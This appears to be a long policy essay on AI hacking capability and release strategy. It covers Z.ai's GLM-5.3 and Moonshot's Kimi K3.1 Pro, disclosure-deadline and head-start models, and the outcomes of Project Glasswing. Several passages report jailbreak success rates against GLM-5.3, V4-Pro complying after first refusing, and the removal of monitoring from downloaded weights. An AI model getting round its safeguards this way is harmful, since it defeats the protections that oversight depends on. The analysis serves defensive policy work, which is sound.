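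GLM-5.3 is also the best evidence that a follower can learn to write exploits without much help from the leader. Z.ai said that it used the same base model as GLM-5.2 and that "every gain comes from post-training", as quoted in noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026). GLM-5.2 had produced no complete exploits on ExploitBench. If Anthropic's classifiers worked as intended, Z.ai could not have copied much of this skill from the public versions of Claude. It may not have needed to, because a computer can check whether an exploit works, so a developer can let its model try many times and reward the successes. Restricted access should therefore delay followers that mainly copy, but not those with enough computing power to train the skill themselves.

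### Delaying the weights

Chinese developers have begun to show some restraint. Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). It used the time to test the model with vetted security partners and strengthen its protections. A researcher at Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety consultancy, knew of no earlier case of a Chinese developer publicly citing safety as the reason for such a delay.

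This was a small-scale staged release, but two weeks is very little time to repair software. Even under Anthropic's newly shortened deadline, maintainers have 30 days to fix a serious flaw.

The protections did not hold up very well after the release either. Z.ai had built systems to screen requests and monitor the model's work, and had trained the model to refuse malicious tasks. Someone who downloads the weights can run the model without the screening and monitoring, leaving only the trained refusals. Fasano and colleagues got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated attempts, using simple techniques that failed against Claude with its safeguards on. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, but UK AISI had found much the same in July with V4-Pro, which sometimes refused a task and then did it when asked again.

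Moonshot also released K3.1 Pro as a hosted model first, on 23 October, and published its weights on 4 November. The gap may have been routine, since Moonshot had also planned one of 11 days for K3. Such a gap is still useful. UK AISI and CAISI published their assessment of K3 four days before the weights were due, so Moonshot could have reconsidered releasing them if the results had been alarming. But the assessors could run only some of their tests because of how Moonshot hosted the model.

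### Filtering the training data

Moonshot also deliberately made K3.1 Pro worse at hacking, which was a more unusual step. Maier (2026) explains in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the model's ability to exploit flaws kept rising as Moonshot extended its training. Moonshot traced the rise to security material in the general training data and security tasks in the later stage of reinforcement learning, where a model learns by trial and error. It removed both and kept the ordinary programming tasks.

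To measure the effect of the filtering, Moonshot tested the model on recently disclosed flaws in programs such as the Linux kernel, with the programs' usual defences switched on. The model received the source code, the compiled program and a short hint, and had three attempts to run its own code on the target. A version trained without the filtering solved 90.5% of the tasks, and the released version solved 81%.

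The filtering doubled the failure rate, from 9.5% to 19%, but removed only about a sixth of the unfiltered version's improvement over K3 (9.5 of 57.2 percentage points). Much of hacking relies on ordinary programming skills, such as reading unfamiliar code, testing a guess and working out why it failed. Moonshot could probably have removed more of the improvement only by making the model worse at programming, which is what most of its customers pay for.

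Moonshot said that it did not want its open weights to "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026). By its own account it kept to this, since K3.1 Pro remained behind closed models that had been public for at least three months. K3.1 Pro also scored below another open-weight model, DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, which got 85.7% on the same test, according to Constantin's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026). Without the filtering, K3.1 Pro would have scored higher than V4.1-Flash. The principle is weak because it limits Moonshot only relative to other models, so whenever a rival releases something more dangerous, Moonshot can do the same and still keep its word.

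Filtering training data is harder to undo than refusal training, because a model trained without the material has to learn the skill, whereas a model trained to refuse still has it. But *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) notes that people who hold a model's weights can add harmful abilities as well as remove safeguards. They would have plenty of material, because researchers have published advisories, patches and demonstration exploits for years. K3.1 Pro can read a million tokens at once, so a user could even put some of this material in the prompt instead of retraining the model.

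GLM-5.3 shows how much later training can add to an existing model, although its developer, Z.ai, is a large company with the equipment for it. Retraining a model of nearly 3 trillion parameters would be expensive for a small criminal group, but less so for a state or another AI company. If any of them published the retrained model, anyone could use it. For now, few attackers have a reason to retrain a model, since they can download V4.1-Flash instead.

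## When a head start protects anyone

Early access helps defenders only if they finish their repairs before attackers get a comparable model, and open-weight models now follow within months. Several mathematical models of this race show what a head start depends on and how a long one can still protect very little. They cannot predict how a particular release will turn out, because nobody has measured most of the quantities in them.

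### The best deadline for publishing a flaw

*Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure* (Arora, Telang and Xu, 2008) presents an early model of this kind, in which a planner decides how long to keep a single flaw secret and a vendor decides when to release the patch. Without pressure, the vendor usually patches later than would be best for society.

Some invented numbers show why. Suppose that producing a patch within *t* days costs the vendor $8.1 million divided by *t*, so a faster patch costs more. Users lose $1,000 for each day the flaw stays secret and unpatched, and the vendor bears a quarter of that through complaints and lost sales. The vendor minimizes its own costs by patching on day 180, when it spends $45,000 on the patch and bears $45,000 of the losses. Patching on day 90 would minimize the combined cost to the vendor and users, at $180,000 instead of $225,000.

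A deadline can remove the difference. Suppose users' losses rise to $16,000 a day once the flaw is public. If the planner promises to publish on day 90, the vendor will patch on day 90, because waiting one more day would save it about $1,000 in work and cost it $4,000 in losses. If the planner published at once, the vendor would patch on day 45, but the total cost would be much higher, at $900,000, with users bearing most of it. The best deadline therefore gives the vendor enough time to write a patch while still making it hurry.

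Arora, Telang and Xu add that a longer deadline does not always produce a better patch. If some users can protect themselves without a patch, the planner can set a shorter deadline, though this sometimes leaves the remaining users worse off.

AI makes secrecy less valuable because other people are more likely to find the same flaw. This is one reason for the shorter deadlines that Project Zero and Anthropic announced in November. In the example, if users lost $9,000 a day even while the flaw was secret, the best day to patch would be day 30. But under a 30-day deadline, the vendor would still find it cheapest to patch on day 45, leaving the flaw public and unpatched for 15 days. For the vendor to meet the deadline, the cost of patching would have to fall by more than half. AI may eventually reduce the cost that much, but *SoK* (2026), a survey of AI in vulnerability research, finds that the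 time vendors take to fix flaws has not yet changed.

*Toward a Theory of Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* (Canann, 2019) adds an attacker who can search for unknown flaws or learn about them from updates. Canann finds that disclosure can be the best policy only if searching is easy for the attacker, who would then attack even without disclosure. Landolt and colleagues infer that as AI makes searching almost effortless, defenders can no longer rely on secrecy. The defenders' remaining advantage is a better model than the attackers have.

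### The race to finish repairs

*Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) applies similar reasoning to the release of a whole model. In its scenario, a developer gives the model to selected defenders now and to the public after a time *T*, while attackers look for a substitute. The head start helps defenders only if their protections are in place before attackers find a substitute and before the public release.

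Defenders finish at a rate of *m* per year, so they take 1/*m* years on average. Attackers find a substitute at a rate of *s* per year. Commey assumes that both rates are constant, so the chance that either side finishes tomorrow doesn't depend on how long it has already been working.

If we divide *t* years into *n* short steps, the chance that defenders don't finish in a given step is about 1 − *mt*/*n*. The chance that they are still working after *t* years is the product of these chances, which approaches e^(−*mt*) as the steps get shorter, where e is about 2.718. The same formula holds for attackers, with *s* in place of *m*, so the chance that neither side has finished by *T* is e^(−(*m* + *s*)*T*), and the chance that at least one has is 1 minus that.

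At any moment, the odds that the next side to finish will be the defenders are *m* to *s*, which is a chance of *m*/(*m* + *s*). The chance that defenders finish first, and before the public release, is therefore:

*m*/(*m* + *s*) × (1 − e^(−(*m* + *s*)*T*))

The table works through three cases. The last column gives the chance if the developer never released the model at all.

| Defenders' average time | Attackers' average time | Public release | Chance that defenders finish first | With no public release |
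|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.8 months (*m* = 2.5) | 4 months (*s* = 3) | After 6 months | 43% | 45% |
| 4.8 months (*m* = 2.5) | 7 months (*s* = 1.71) | After 6 months | 52% | 59% |
| 2 years (*m* = 0.5) | 3 months (*s* = 4) | After 1 year | 11% | 11% |

In the first case, defenders finish first 43% of the time, attackers find a substitute first 51% of the time, and neither side has finished by the public release in the other 6%. Waiting a year before the release would raise the defenders' chance only to 45%, while working twice as fast would raise it to 61%. The third case is Commey's example of a seemingly generous window that is nearly worthless, because defenders take eight times as long as attackers.

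A very short head start gives little protection, even when attackers can't find a substitute for the withheld model. Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks, and defenders working at the speed in the first two cases would have had about a 9% chance of finishing in that time.

The four- and seven-month figures come from the UK AI Security Institute's estimate of the open-weight lag, but Commey warns that a release lag is not the time an attacker needs to find a substitute. An attacker might steal the model or use a rival developer's before any open-weight model catches up. The rates of independent routes add together, so if attackers in the first case had another route that took a year on average, *s* would be 4 and the defenders' chance would fall from 43% to 37%. Attackers might also need longer than the lag because they have to get a downloaded model running, and Moonshot recommends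 at least 64 specialised chips for Kimi K3.

Constant rates also describe open-weight releases poorly, because these give everyone the model on the same day. If attackers had no other route and such a release always came after exactly four months, the defenders' chance would be 57% rather than 43%. If it came after seven months, the six-month window would end first and the chance would be 71%. Constant rates probably overstate the defenders' chance at the start, because they allow some chance of finishing on the first day, when nobody could yet have written, tested and shipped a patch.

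The 43% chance applies to one typical deployment by the chosen partners, not to all the world's software. If the partners maintain a fifth of the software at risk, they will on average protect about 9% of all at-risk software in time. Commey's value of 2.5 for *m* is also an assumption, since nobody has measured how quickly defenders turn access to a model into working protection.

### Whose access a restriction delays

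While a developer restricts its model, sophisticated attackers and defenders outside the programme both need a substitute. Commey compares how long each group would have the capability, discounting future years at rate *d*. A group that finds substitutes at rate *r* gets *r*/(*d*(*r* + *d*)) discounted years of access. This number always rises with *r*, so restriction gives attackers more discounted access time than these defenders exactly when attackers find substitutes faster. Commey calls this access inversion, because a measure meant to keep attackers behind puts them ahead.

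In Commey's illustrative baseline, attackers take about 13 months on average to gain access, defenders take 17, and the discount rate is 35% a year. Attackers then get 2.09 discounted years of access and defenders get 1.90. If the developer released the model immediately, both would get 2.86.

The apparent fairness of equal access is not a sufficient reason for the developer to release the model. After a year of restriction, attackers in this example would have a 61% chance of having found a substitute, compared with 50% for defenders. Releasing the model would therefore raise the attackers' chance of access by less than the defenders'. But the increase would be largest for casual attackers, who might never have found a substitute, and the release would be irreversible.

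The model may also be more useful to one side than to the other. In another of Commey's examples, attackers find substitutes four times as fast as defenders, but the model is five times as useful to attackers as to defenders. After a year, a release would have added 0.68 units of capability for attackers and 0.61 for defenders, despite the access inversion.

When the main concern is a state that already has an equally good model, restriction is justified only if it prevents enough casual misuse and lasting harm to outweigh what defenders lose.

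### Four release policies compared

Commey then combines these considerations in a simulation that scores four policies on their benefits and harms. Under controlled access, the developer keeps the weights. Under a defender-first policy, selected defenders get the model early and everyone can download it later. Under the other two policies, the developer publishes the weights immediately, either with safeguards or with minimal restrictions. Commey assumes that sophisticated attackers remove the safeguards, while some casual ones do not.

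Commey ran it with 2,048 combinations of 13 inputs, including the speed of each side, the amount of casual misuse and the benefits of openness. The table shows how often each policy scored best.

| Policy | Reference ranges | Wider ranges |
|---|---|---|
| Open weights with safeguards | 43.6% | 33.4% |
| Early access for defenders, then open weights | 31.3% | 23.7% |
| Controlled access | 18.3% | 32.3% |
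| Open weights with minimal restrictions | 6.8% | 10.6% |

These percentages count combinations that Commey chose to include, so they are not the probabilities that each policy is right. In the reference ranges, for example, attackers find substitutes between 0.3 and 3 times as fast as defenders. Widening this range to between 0.15 and 4 times, and the others similarly, brings controlled access almost level with safeguarded open weights. With narrower ranges, controlled access wins in only 7.7% of combinations.

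The results also depend on how much benefit openness is assumed to bring. Commey's baseline gives safeguarded open weights more than four times the yearly benefit of controlled access, from gains such as privacy, competition and local control. Within the reference ranges, controlled access comes out ahead in 31.5% of the combinations where these extra benefits are smallest and 6.5% of those where they are largest. Someone who cares mainly about security could accept every other assumption and still reject the ranking.

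Early access for defenders scores best at the baseline, narrowly ahead of safeguarded open weights. The best window is 1.72 years, but Commey cautions against treating this as a recommendation because the simulation allowed at most two years. When Commey added a delay for both sides between downloading the model and using it effectively, immediate release with safeguards beat early access only if the delay was shorter for defenders than for attackers.

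Anthropic's approach with the Mythos models falls between these policies, because the later public versions had safeguards and Anthropic never published the weights. If the safeguards work, the defenders' head start continues past the public release until attackers find a substitute, so the formula applies as if there had been no public release.

### Why equal tools can favour attackers

Landolt and colleagues model the steps that Commey reduces to a single rate. In their game, a developer decides when attackers will get a new model, and then a defender and an attacker compete over a few software flaws. Each can attempt one step a week. The defender must find a flaw, write a patch, test it and ship it, after which users take nine weeks to install it. The attacker only has to find the flaw and write an exploit, or work backwards from the patch once it ships.

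Each side's weekly chance of completing a step depends on which model it uses. With Claude Mythos Preview, for example, the estimated weekly chance is 31% for finding a flaw and 26% for writing an exploit. At 31% a week, finding a flaw takes an average of 1/0.31, or about 3.2 weeks. Adding up the steps for a single flaw gives the following times when both sides have the same model.

| Model | Average time to an exploit | Average time to ship a patch |
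|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 39.3 weeks | 34.7 weeks |
| OpenAI o4-mini | 22.6 weeks | 21.0 weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 14.2 weeks | 15.0 weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 11.7 weeks | 13.2 weeks |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7.1 weeks | 10.2 weeks |

With the older models, defenders on average ship their patch before attackers finish an exploit, but with the newer models attackers finish first. This is partly because the estimated gains are larger for attack than for defense, especially with Mythos Preview. It is also because AI does not speed up shipping, which takes a week, or installation, which takes nine more weeks. Developing a patch faster therefore shortens users' wait only slightly, while attackers can use their exploit as soon as they have it.

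Landolt and colleagues call this a Red Queen's race, after the character in *Through the Looking-Glass* who must keep running to stay in the same place. When both sides move from GPT-4o to Mythos Preview, the game's measure of attack frequency rises from 0.27 to 0.34, but the defender's losses hardly change.

With early access, a defender using Mythos Preview ships a patch after 10.2 weeks on average, while an attacker still using Opus 4.6 needs 11.7 weeks to develop an exploit. When there are two flaws, the developer's best choice is to give the defender the new model 24 weeks early, which lowers the attack frequency from 0.34 to 0.27. Many attacks still succeed because the defender's lead of a week and a half is short compared with the nine weeks it takes to install the patch.

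Landolt and colleagues tested this result by randomly varying the estimated abilities 150 times for each of four successive model releases. Early access was the developer's best choice in 80% of trials for the move from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6, in 95% for the move to Mythos Preview, and in between 80% and 95% for the other two.

"Best" here means best for a developer that counts the defender's losses as its own and assigns a small penalty to each week of delay. Landolt and colleagues had no public data from which to set that penalty. A larger penalty shortens the window and can eliminate it, so the case for early access is better supported than the case for any particular window length.

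### Estimates, perfect information and leaks

Landolt and colleagues estimated the game's weekly chances, which nobody has observed, using a panel of five simulated experts. GPT-5.1 played all five, who read benchmark results and discussed their estimates. Two of the researchers, Lorenz and Fritz, had developed this method earlier and tested it in *Scalable Delphi* (2026) by asking such panels to predict how well AI agents would score on three security benchmarks. Predictions from the two leading models they tried correlated closely with the true scores (0.91 to 0.98).

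That is good evidence that the panels can interpret benchmarks, but weaker evidence for the game, because a benchmark prediction can be checked against the actual score, while nobody knows the true weekly chance of writing a patch. The panels were also overconfident, since the ranges they considered plausible contained the true score only 39% to 80% of the time. On one benchmark, their largest error came when an agent outperformed every example they had seen, which is also what made Mythos Preview unusual.

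The random trials do not remove this problem, because they vary the estimates only as much as the five panellists disagreed, and five roles played by one model could all make the same mistake. The 95% figure therefore measures how robust the result is to the panellists' disagreements, not how likely the result is to be true.

The game also lets the defender see everything the attacker does. A real defender does not know which flaw an attacker is working on, so cannot time a patch around it. Landolt and colleagues accept that this makes the defender too strong, but argue that it does not affect the choice of release policy, since the benefit comes from having the better model. This is plausible because the defender has the same unrealistic advantage under every policy, but Landolt and colleagues did not solve a version of the game without that advantage.

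A more serious assumption is that attackers stay one generation behind for the whole window and cannot steal the new model or use a rival's. In Commey's terms, *s* is zero until the public release. If attackers took four months on average to find a substitute, the chance that none had found one after 24 weeks would be only 25%. With an average of seven months, it would be 45%. In reality, GLM-5.3 nearly matched Mythos Preview at building exploits after about 20 weeks, so a 24-week window would have lost much of its value, but only in its last month.

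Information about flaws can leak as well. Schneier (2026), in *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline*, quotes a developer whose AI agents found an unpatched flaw from only a rough idea of it. The more people discuss a flaw, the more likely such a hint is to get out. Attackers would not need the newest model to use the hint, so giving defenders early access could sometimes speed up attackers too.

The game's attackers are also rather slow to exploit patches. Even with Mythos Preview, they take more than three weeks on average to turn a patch into an exploit, while Silvanovich recommends assuming that attackers need no time. *Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (Cosandal, Etcibasi and colleagues, 2026) reports that in one 2026 campaign against recently disclosed flaws, an attacker with hundreds of AI agents broke into the first real target in under four hours.

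If every patch gave attackers an instant exploit, early access would help defenders write patches sooner but would not protect users while they installed them. In the game, another ninth of users become safe each week, so attacks that began the moment a patch appeared would do as much damage as five weeks of attacks with every user unprotected. If installation took three weeks instead of nine, the damage would equal two weeks of such attacks. Faster updates would help however long the head start was.

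### When repairs pile up

Commey's *m* is constant, but fixes may take longer to arrive as a better model brings defenders more work. *When Discovery Outpaces Remediation* (Faghani, 2026) treats repair as a queue that grows whenever valid reports arrive faster than people can handle them. Suppose a team can fix 10 flaws a week and a new model sends it 30. After half a year, 520 flaws will be waiting, and the newest will take another year to reach the front. The team still works as fast as before, but flaws wait much longer on average to be fixed.

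Faghani distinguishes the initial rush of old flaws from the steady flow of new ones that comes with new code. A team can recover from the rush if it can keep up with the flow; otherwise, no head start will be long enough. Overload also makes reports harder to sort, so serious flaws may wait behind trivial ones.

A long queue of reported but unfixed flaws adds less risk than its length suggests, because the flaws existed before anyone reported them. The queue does most harm when details leak or a deadline forces publication. Large companies may have spare capacity to fix more flaws, since Mosk finds that the firms with early access to Mythos Preview fixed reported flaws as quickly as before, but volunteer projects have much less.

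Cosandal and colleagues ask how defenders should divide their effort between finding flaws and repairing them. In their model, attackers who exploit a flaw attract others, and the average number of attacks stays finite only if defenders both find and repair flaws fast enough to stay ahead of that growth. In one example, AI improved attackers and defenders by the same factor, but the average still grew without limit because defenders could patch quickly enough but no longer found flaws quickly enough.

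Defenders with a fixed amount of effort do best when they find flaws at the same rate as their spare repair capacity can fix them. If they have 10 units of effort and repairing new flaws takes 4, they should spend 3 on finding flaws and 7 on repairs, which leaves 3 units to repair the flaws they find. If a developer gives them a better tool for finding flaws, they need fewer than 3 units to find the same number, and they benefit most if they can move the saved effort into repairs.

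## What Project Glasswing's head start achieved

The companies that received Claude Mythos Preview early found and fixed many more flaws than they had before. Nobody has yet shown that attackers did them less harm as a result. Volunteer projects gained less, because Anthropic reported flaws several times faster than the projects patched them.

### A comparison with Chinese firms

The most detailed evidence comes from Mosk, of Queen Mary University of London, who used the public record of software flaws. A disclosed flaw normally receives a CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) number, and its entry lists the date, the product and often the person who found it. Mosk collected all 176,384 CVEs published between January 2024 and October 2026, added 720 entries that appear only in China's national database, and matched them with two catalogues of flaws that attackers have used.

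Mosk compared 13 firms that had access with 267 Chinese firms from October 2025 to September 2026, six months on either side of the launch. The 13 are the twelve named at the launch and IBM, which joined in May. A rise in their disclosures would prove little by itself, because AI tools were improving for everyone, so Mosk needed similar firms without access. Chinese firms are a usable comparison for the whole period because Anthropic's terms had excluded all Chinese-owned companies since September 2025, and many of them make comparable phones, routers and operating systems. Other large Western firms can serve as a comparison only until the end of May, because Anthropic expanded the programme on 2 June without naming the new members.

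The method assumes that without Glasswing, disclosures would have grown at the same percentage rate in both groups. Mosk tested this by running the analysis as if the launch had happened a year earlier, and found no gap. Tighter Chinese disclosure rules could also have created a false effect, but Chinese firms published more of their own flaws after the launch.

| Measure | Glasswing firms before | Change | Compared with |
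|---|---|---|---|
| Flaws disclosed per firm each month | 29 | About 36 more (+120%) | Chinese firms |
| High-impact flaws disclosed per firm each month | 14 | About 23 more (+150%) | Chinese firms |
| Share exploited within a month of disclosure | 1.4% | Down 0.9 points | Chinese firms |
| Share already exploited when disclosed (zero-days) | 1.2% | Down 0.8 points, or about 70% | Chinese firms |
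| Flaws exploited within three months, all 13 firms together, per month of disclosure | About 6.5 | No clear change | 26 large non-Chinese firms |

The extra disclosures appear to be new discoveries rather than old flaws that the firms already knew about and finally published. A firm reserves a CVE number when it accepts or confirms a flaw, and the median wait between reservation and publication fell from 75 days to 22. Clearing a backlog would have lengthened that wait. The average number of published flaws found by the firms' own teams also rose, from about 4 a month to 32. The model found harder flaws as well as easy ones. Flaws that no automatic test can confirm, such as a missing permission check, increased about as much as those that crash the program.

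The Glasswing firms did not become slower at fixing flaws relative to other vendors, and Mosk can rule out a slowdown of more than about 13%. This comparison uses data from the Zero Day Initiative, which passes outside researchers' findings to vendors, records when it reports each flaw, and publishes an advisory once a fix is out. Linux distributions such as Debian and Ubuntu still took a median of one day to pass fixes on to users. These figures cover only flaws that have been both fixed and disclosed. Anthropic had also chosen some of the largest software companies in the world, with large security teams, so a hospital or a small vendor with the same model might not have kept up.

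Mythos Preview's own share of the rise is less certain, because Chinese firms could not use any of Anthropic's models, including Claude Opus 4.6, which everyone else could buy from February. Mosk separates the two, attributing an increase of about 63% to Mythos Preview access and another 57% to the period since Opus 4.6 came out. Compared with the 26 large non-Chinese firms, which also had access to Opus 4.6, the increase is only about 40%, and that estimate is less precise.

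But that last comparison ends in May, before most of the growth. Microsoft averaged about 100 disclosures a month before the launch, 178 in April and May, and 592 from June to September. By the summer, other companies were catching up. Oracle, which was not a launch partner, averaged 28 a month before April and 719 from June. The later figures therefore reflect the wider use of AI to find bugs as well as a few firms' early access to one model.

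### Fewer attacks or a smaller share

The table shows a fall in the share of flaws that were exploited, but this does not mean that there were fewer attacks. Before the launch, the 13 firms together disclosed about 380 flaws a month, and attackers exploited about 6.5 of them (1.7%) within three months. If the firms disclose 760 flaws a month and attackers still exploit 6.5, the share drops to 0.9%, but customers are no safer.

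As a company scans more of its own code, the share of zero-days among its disclosures tends to fall, even if attackers use just as many. This is because scanning mostly finds flaws that nobody has used, while companies often learn of zero-days from attacks already under way.

Still, the unchanged number is mildly good news, because the increase in disclosures could have led to more attacks. Mosk found that public exploit code for the Glasswing firms' flaws increased by about two thirds, roughly in line with disclosures. A standard forecasting system also gave the additional flaws the same likelihood of attracting attacks as earlier ones. Yet there is no sign that attackers used the additional flaws, at least in the first three months.

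Showing that Glasswing prevented harm requires evidence that attackers would otherwise have found and used some of the flaws the partners fixed. In that case, the number of zero-days that attackers use would eventually fall. It had not fallen, but a fall this soon was unlikely, because before the launch attackers had developed most of the zero-days they used between April and September.

The count is also too small to support a firm conclusion. It covers flaws published up to May, so it includes only two months in which the Glasswing firms had access, and those firms have about four zero-days a month between them. Mosk's estimate is compatible with anything from a fall of nearly three quarters to a rise of more than 80%. The change in the shares is better supported but not conclusive. In the main period, only eight of the Chinese firms' flaws were known to have been exploited within three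 months of publication, against 59 of the Glasswing firms', partly because evidence of attacks on Chinese products usually takes months to appear. The fall in the zero-day share is similar, at about 60%, when measured against the large non-Chinese firms. Mosk calls the decline in exploitation "suggestive rather than established".

### Researchers and firms without access

Outside researchers find many of the flaws in large companies' software and report them for a bounty. These researchers had no access to Mythos Preview, and from April they were competing with companies that did. Mosk followed 7,237 of them who had reported at least one flaw in 2024. After the launch, those who had worked only on the Glasswing firms' code reported 57% fewer flaws in that code than researchers without that history, and about two and a half times as many in the code of other non-Chinese companies. They were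 as likely as before to be active in a given month.

In absolute terms the shift is small, about one fewer flaw in the Glasswing firms' code every two years for the 981 researchers who had done most of their work on it. Some of the decline may have begun in 2025, before anyone had the model. Reports from outsiders to the Glasswing firms still roughly tripled, mostly thanks to people who had not reported anything in 2024. But if experienced researchers did move elsewhere, some of the benefit of early access reached companies that never had the model, because more people were searching their code.

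Companies can also set rules for this competition. Mozilla reserves seven days for its own automated tools to find a security issue, after seeing outside researchers race those tools to report the same bugs.

The movement of researchers only partly offsets the gap between firms with access and those without. Mosk likens the arrangement to an export control imposed by a private company, and estimates that the partners roughly doubled the number of hidden flaws they removed, relative to the excluded Chinese firms. In *5 Takes on Mythos*, foxphilip similarly complained that middle powers were losing access to an important capability.

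Disclosure counts measure this gap imperfectly because they do not show how many flaws remain, and a company that publishes few may have good code or may not have looked. The gap is also partly temporary. Anthropic's June expansion reached other countries, and by the end of August Chinese firms could download GLM-5.3. The quick spread of open-weight models shortens the partners' head start, but it also gives defenders whom Anthropic excludes access to capable models sooner.

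### Better at exploiting, perhaps not at finding

Mozilla's experience with Firefox shows what a well-prepared team could do with early access. Mozilla announced in *The zero-days are numbered* that Firefox 150, released in April, fixed 271 vulnerabilities that an early version of Mythos Preview had identified. It rated 180 of them high severity, 80 moderate and 11 low. Some were very old, including a 20-year-old bug in the code that handles XSLT, a language for transforming web documents. Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in total in April, compared with 20 to 30 in a typical month of 2025.

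The new model was only part of the reason Mozilla fixed so many bugs. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* says its engineers had already built a system around Opus 4.6, in which the model proposes a bug in a particular file, then writes and runs a test to check it. Other parts of the system remove duplicates and send the results to the right engineers. Mozilla was already making 60 to 70 fixes a month in February and March, before it switched to the new model. 80,000 Hours' *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?* concludes from these figures that the search system and the model each made a large difference. The effort also took more than 100 people, which no volunteer project could easily match.

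Mozilla rates a bug high-severity when it causes certain kinds of memory error, without checking whether anyone could build an exploit, so some bugs with that rating may be of no use to an attacker. The model also often failed. Mozilla's logs record its repeated attempts to escape the browser's sandbox by a route that an earlier design change had closed.

Mozilla does not expect stronger models to turn up an endless supply of stranger bugs, because Mythos Preview found nothing that an elite human researcher could not have found. It argues that the defects are finite and that defenders can now find them all. Later evidence is mixed. In November, researchers using GPT-6 Cyber found 81 high-severity Firefox flaws, fewer than the earlier 180, which is consistent with a shrinking supply. But the two searches differed in method and probably in cost, and programmers had been changing the code in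 between.

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviewed all the public evidence in June and assessed two skills separately. For exploiting flaws, it combined about fifteen tests into an index and found Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (plausible range 3 to 13 months) and GPT-5.5 only two or three months ahead. Some people had thought the two models equal because they had seen results for an earlier version of Mythos Preview, or from tests on which both scored close to the maximum.

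There was no good test of the ability to find flaws, so Epoch AI counted the serious flaws that 21 large organisations had disclosed. The count was 142% above the 2025 average in April and 262% above it in May. Epoch AI (2026) later put the July total at about 2,500, five times the highest monthly total before the Mythos announcement. But the partners were also spending much more on searching for flaws, with help from Anthropic's credits, and OpenAI had started Daybreak in May. Older models might have found many of the same flaws if someone had paid for as much searching.

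The curl project is one of the few cases where several AI tools had scanned the code before Mythos Preview did. Of the five findings Mythos Preview reported, one turned out to be a minor vulnerability. Stenberg, curl's lead developer, saw no sign that it was better at finding issues than the earlier tools. One heavily audited program is a weak basis for a general judgement, but the result is consistent with Mozilla's success with Opus 4.6.

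Epoch AI thinks the model's advantage in this work may be mainly in judging the flaws it finds. A model that can write an exploit can use one to check that a flaw is real, which saves people time. People still had many findings to check. Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026) reported that about 30% of the flaws that Palo Alto Networks' models flagged were false alarms, although the rate fell as the company gave the models more information about its products.

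If Epoch AI is right, much of what Glasswing achieved came from money and organised effort, and a developer could have funded and organised the same kind of work with a public model. The case for restricting Mythos Preview would then rest mainly on its ability to write exploits.

### More reports than patches

By 22 May about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws, according to Anthropic, and had disclosed only a minority of them. Mosk's estimate for the 13 firms is equivalent to about 470 extra disclosures a month. Part of the difference comes from the larger number of partners and from how companies count flaws. Mozilla, for example, filed 316 bugs in Firefox 150 under three CVE numbers. But many flaws were probably waiting for a fix, and Mosk suggests that the capacity to fix them may have limited how many the firms disclosed.

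The backlog is easier to see in open-source software, where Anthropic does the searching and publishes its progress. The table shows Anthropic's figures from May, some of them from its public dashboard, and the dashboard's figures from November.

| Open-source flaws found with Claude | 22 May | 2 November |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
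| Known to have a patch | 97 | 629 |
| Reported, with no known patch | 1,499 | 4,458 |

Between those dates, Anthropic reported about 149 flaws a week and learned of about 23 patches a week. The share of reported flaws with a patch doubled from 6% to 12%, but the number without one tripled. Reporting was also slow because people had to confirm most findings first. Anthropic said outside security firms had reviewed only 6,376 of the candidates by November. Some maintainers had asked Anthropic in the spring to send reports more slowly.

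Companies that scan their own code can patch it much faster because they don't have to persuade a volunteer to make the changes. In the three weeks after Anthropic launched Claude Security, customers used the publicly available Claude Opus 4.7 to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities.

The open-source figures somewhat overstate the problem. Anthropic sends some reports unchecked, occasionally at maintainers' request, and these may include false alarms. Maintainers can also fix a flaw without telling Anthropic, or decide it is not worth fixing.

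Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, was more critical after examining the disclosure ledger that Anthropic keeps alongside the dashboard. About five months into the project, the ledger listed 202 fixed findings and 245 withdrawn ones, while Anthropic claimed 421 patches on the dashboard. Of the flaws that both Claude and the maintainers had rated, Claude called 91.5% high or critical, but the maintainers agreed on only 51.3%. Maintainers had patched 18 of the flaws before Anthropic reported them. Garrity, who works for VulnCheck, a company that sells its own vulnerability information, still considers AI very useful for finding vulnerabilities. The gap in severity ratings is a good reason to treat Anthropic's figure of 10,000 with caution. As of May, independent reviewers had confirmed 90.6% of the open-source findings they checked as real, but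 only 62.4% as high or critical.

By the autumn, the strain had spread well beyond open-source projects. In July, APNIC's *Rising CVEs in the AI epoch* (2026) reported a revised forecast of about 66,000 disclosed flaws for the year and attributed the increase to changes in reporting as well as to AI. The total passed 100,000 on 13 November, more than double the 2025 total (Hendrix and Faler, *Bugmageddon?*, 2026). Microsoft's monthly updates set a record in July with 622 fixes, then exceeded 1,000 in both October and November (myITforum, *Patching under AI pressure*, 2026).

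Organisations that run the software also have to test and install each fix. Bank of America brought in 1,000 contractors to patch flaws that Mythos had found. In mid-November, outages hit three of Glasswing's launch partners (Microsoft, Apple and JPMorgan Chase), as well as the Federal Aviation Administration and the National Security Agency, within about a week. Hendrix and Faler relay the suspicion that hurried patches were to blame, so even organisations with the longest head start may have struggled to install fixes safely.

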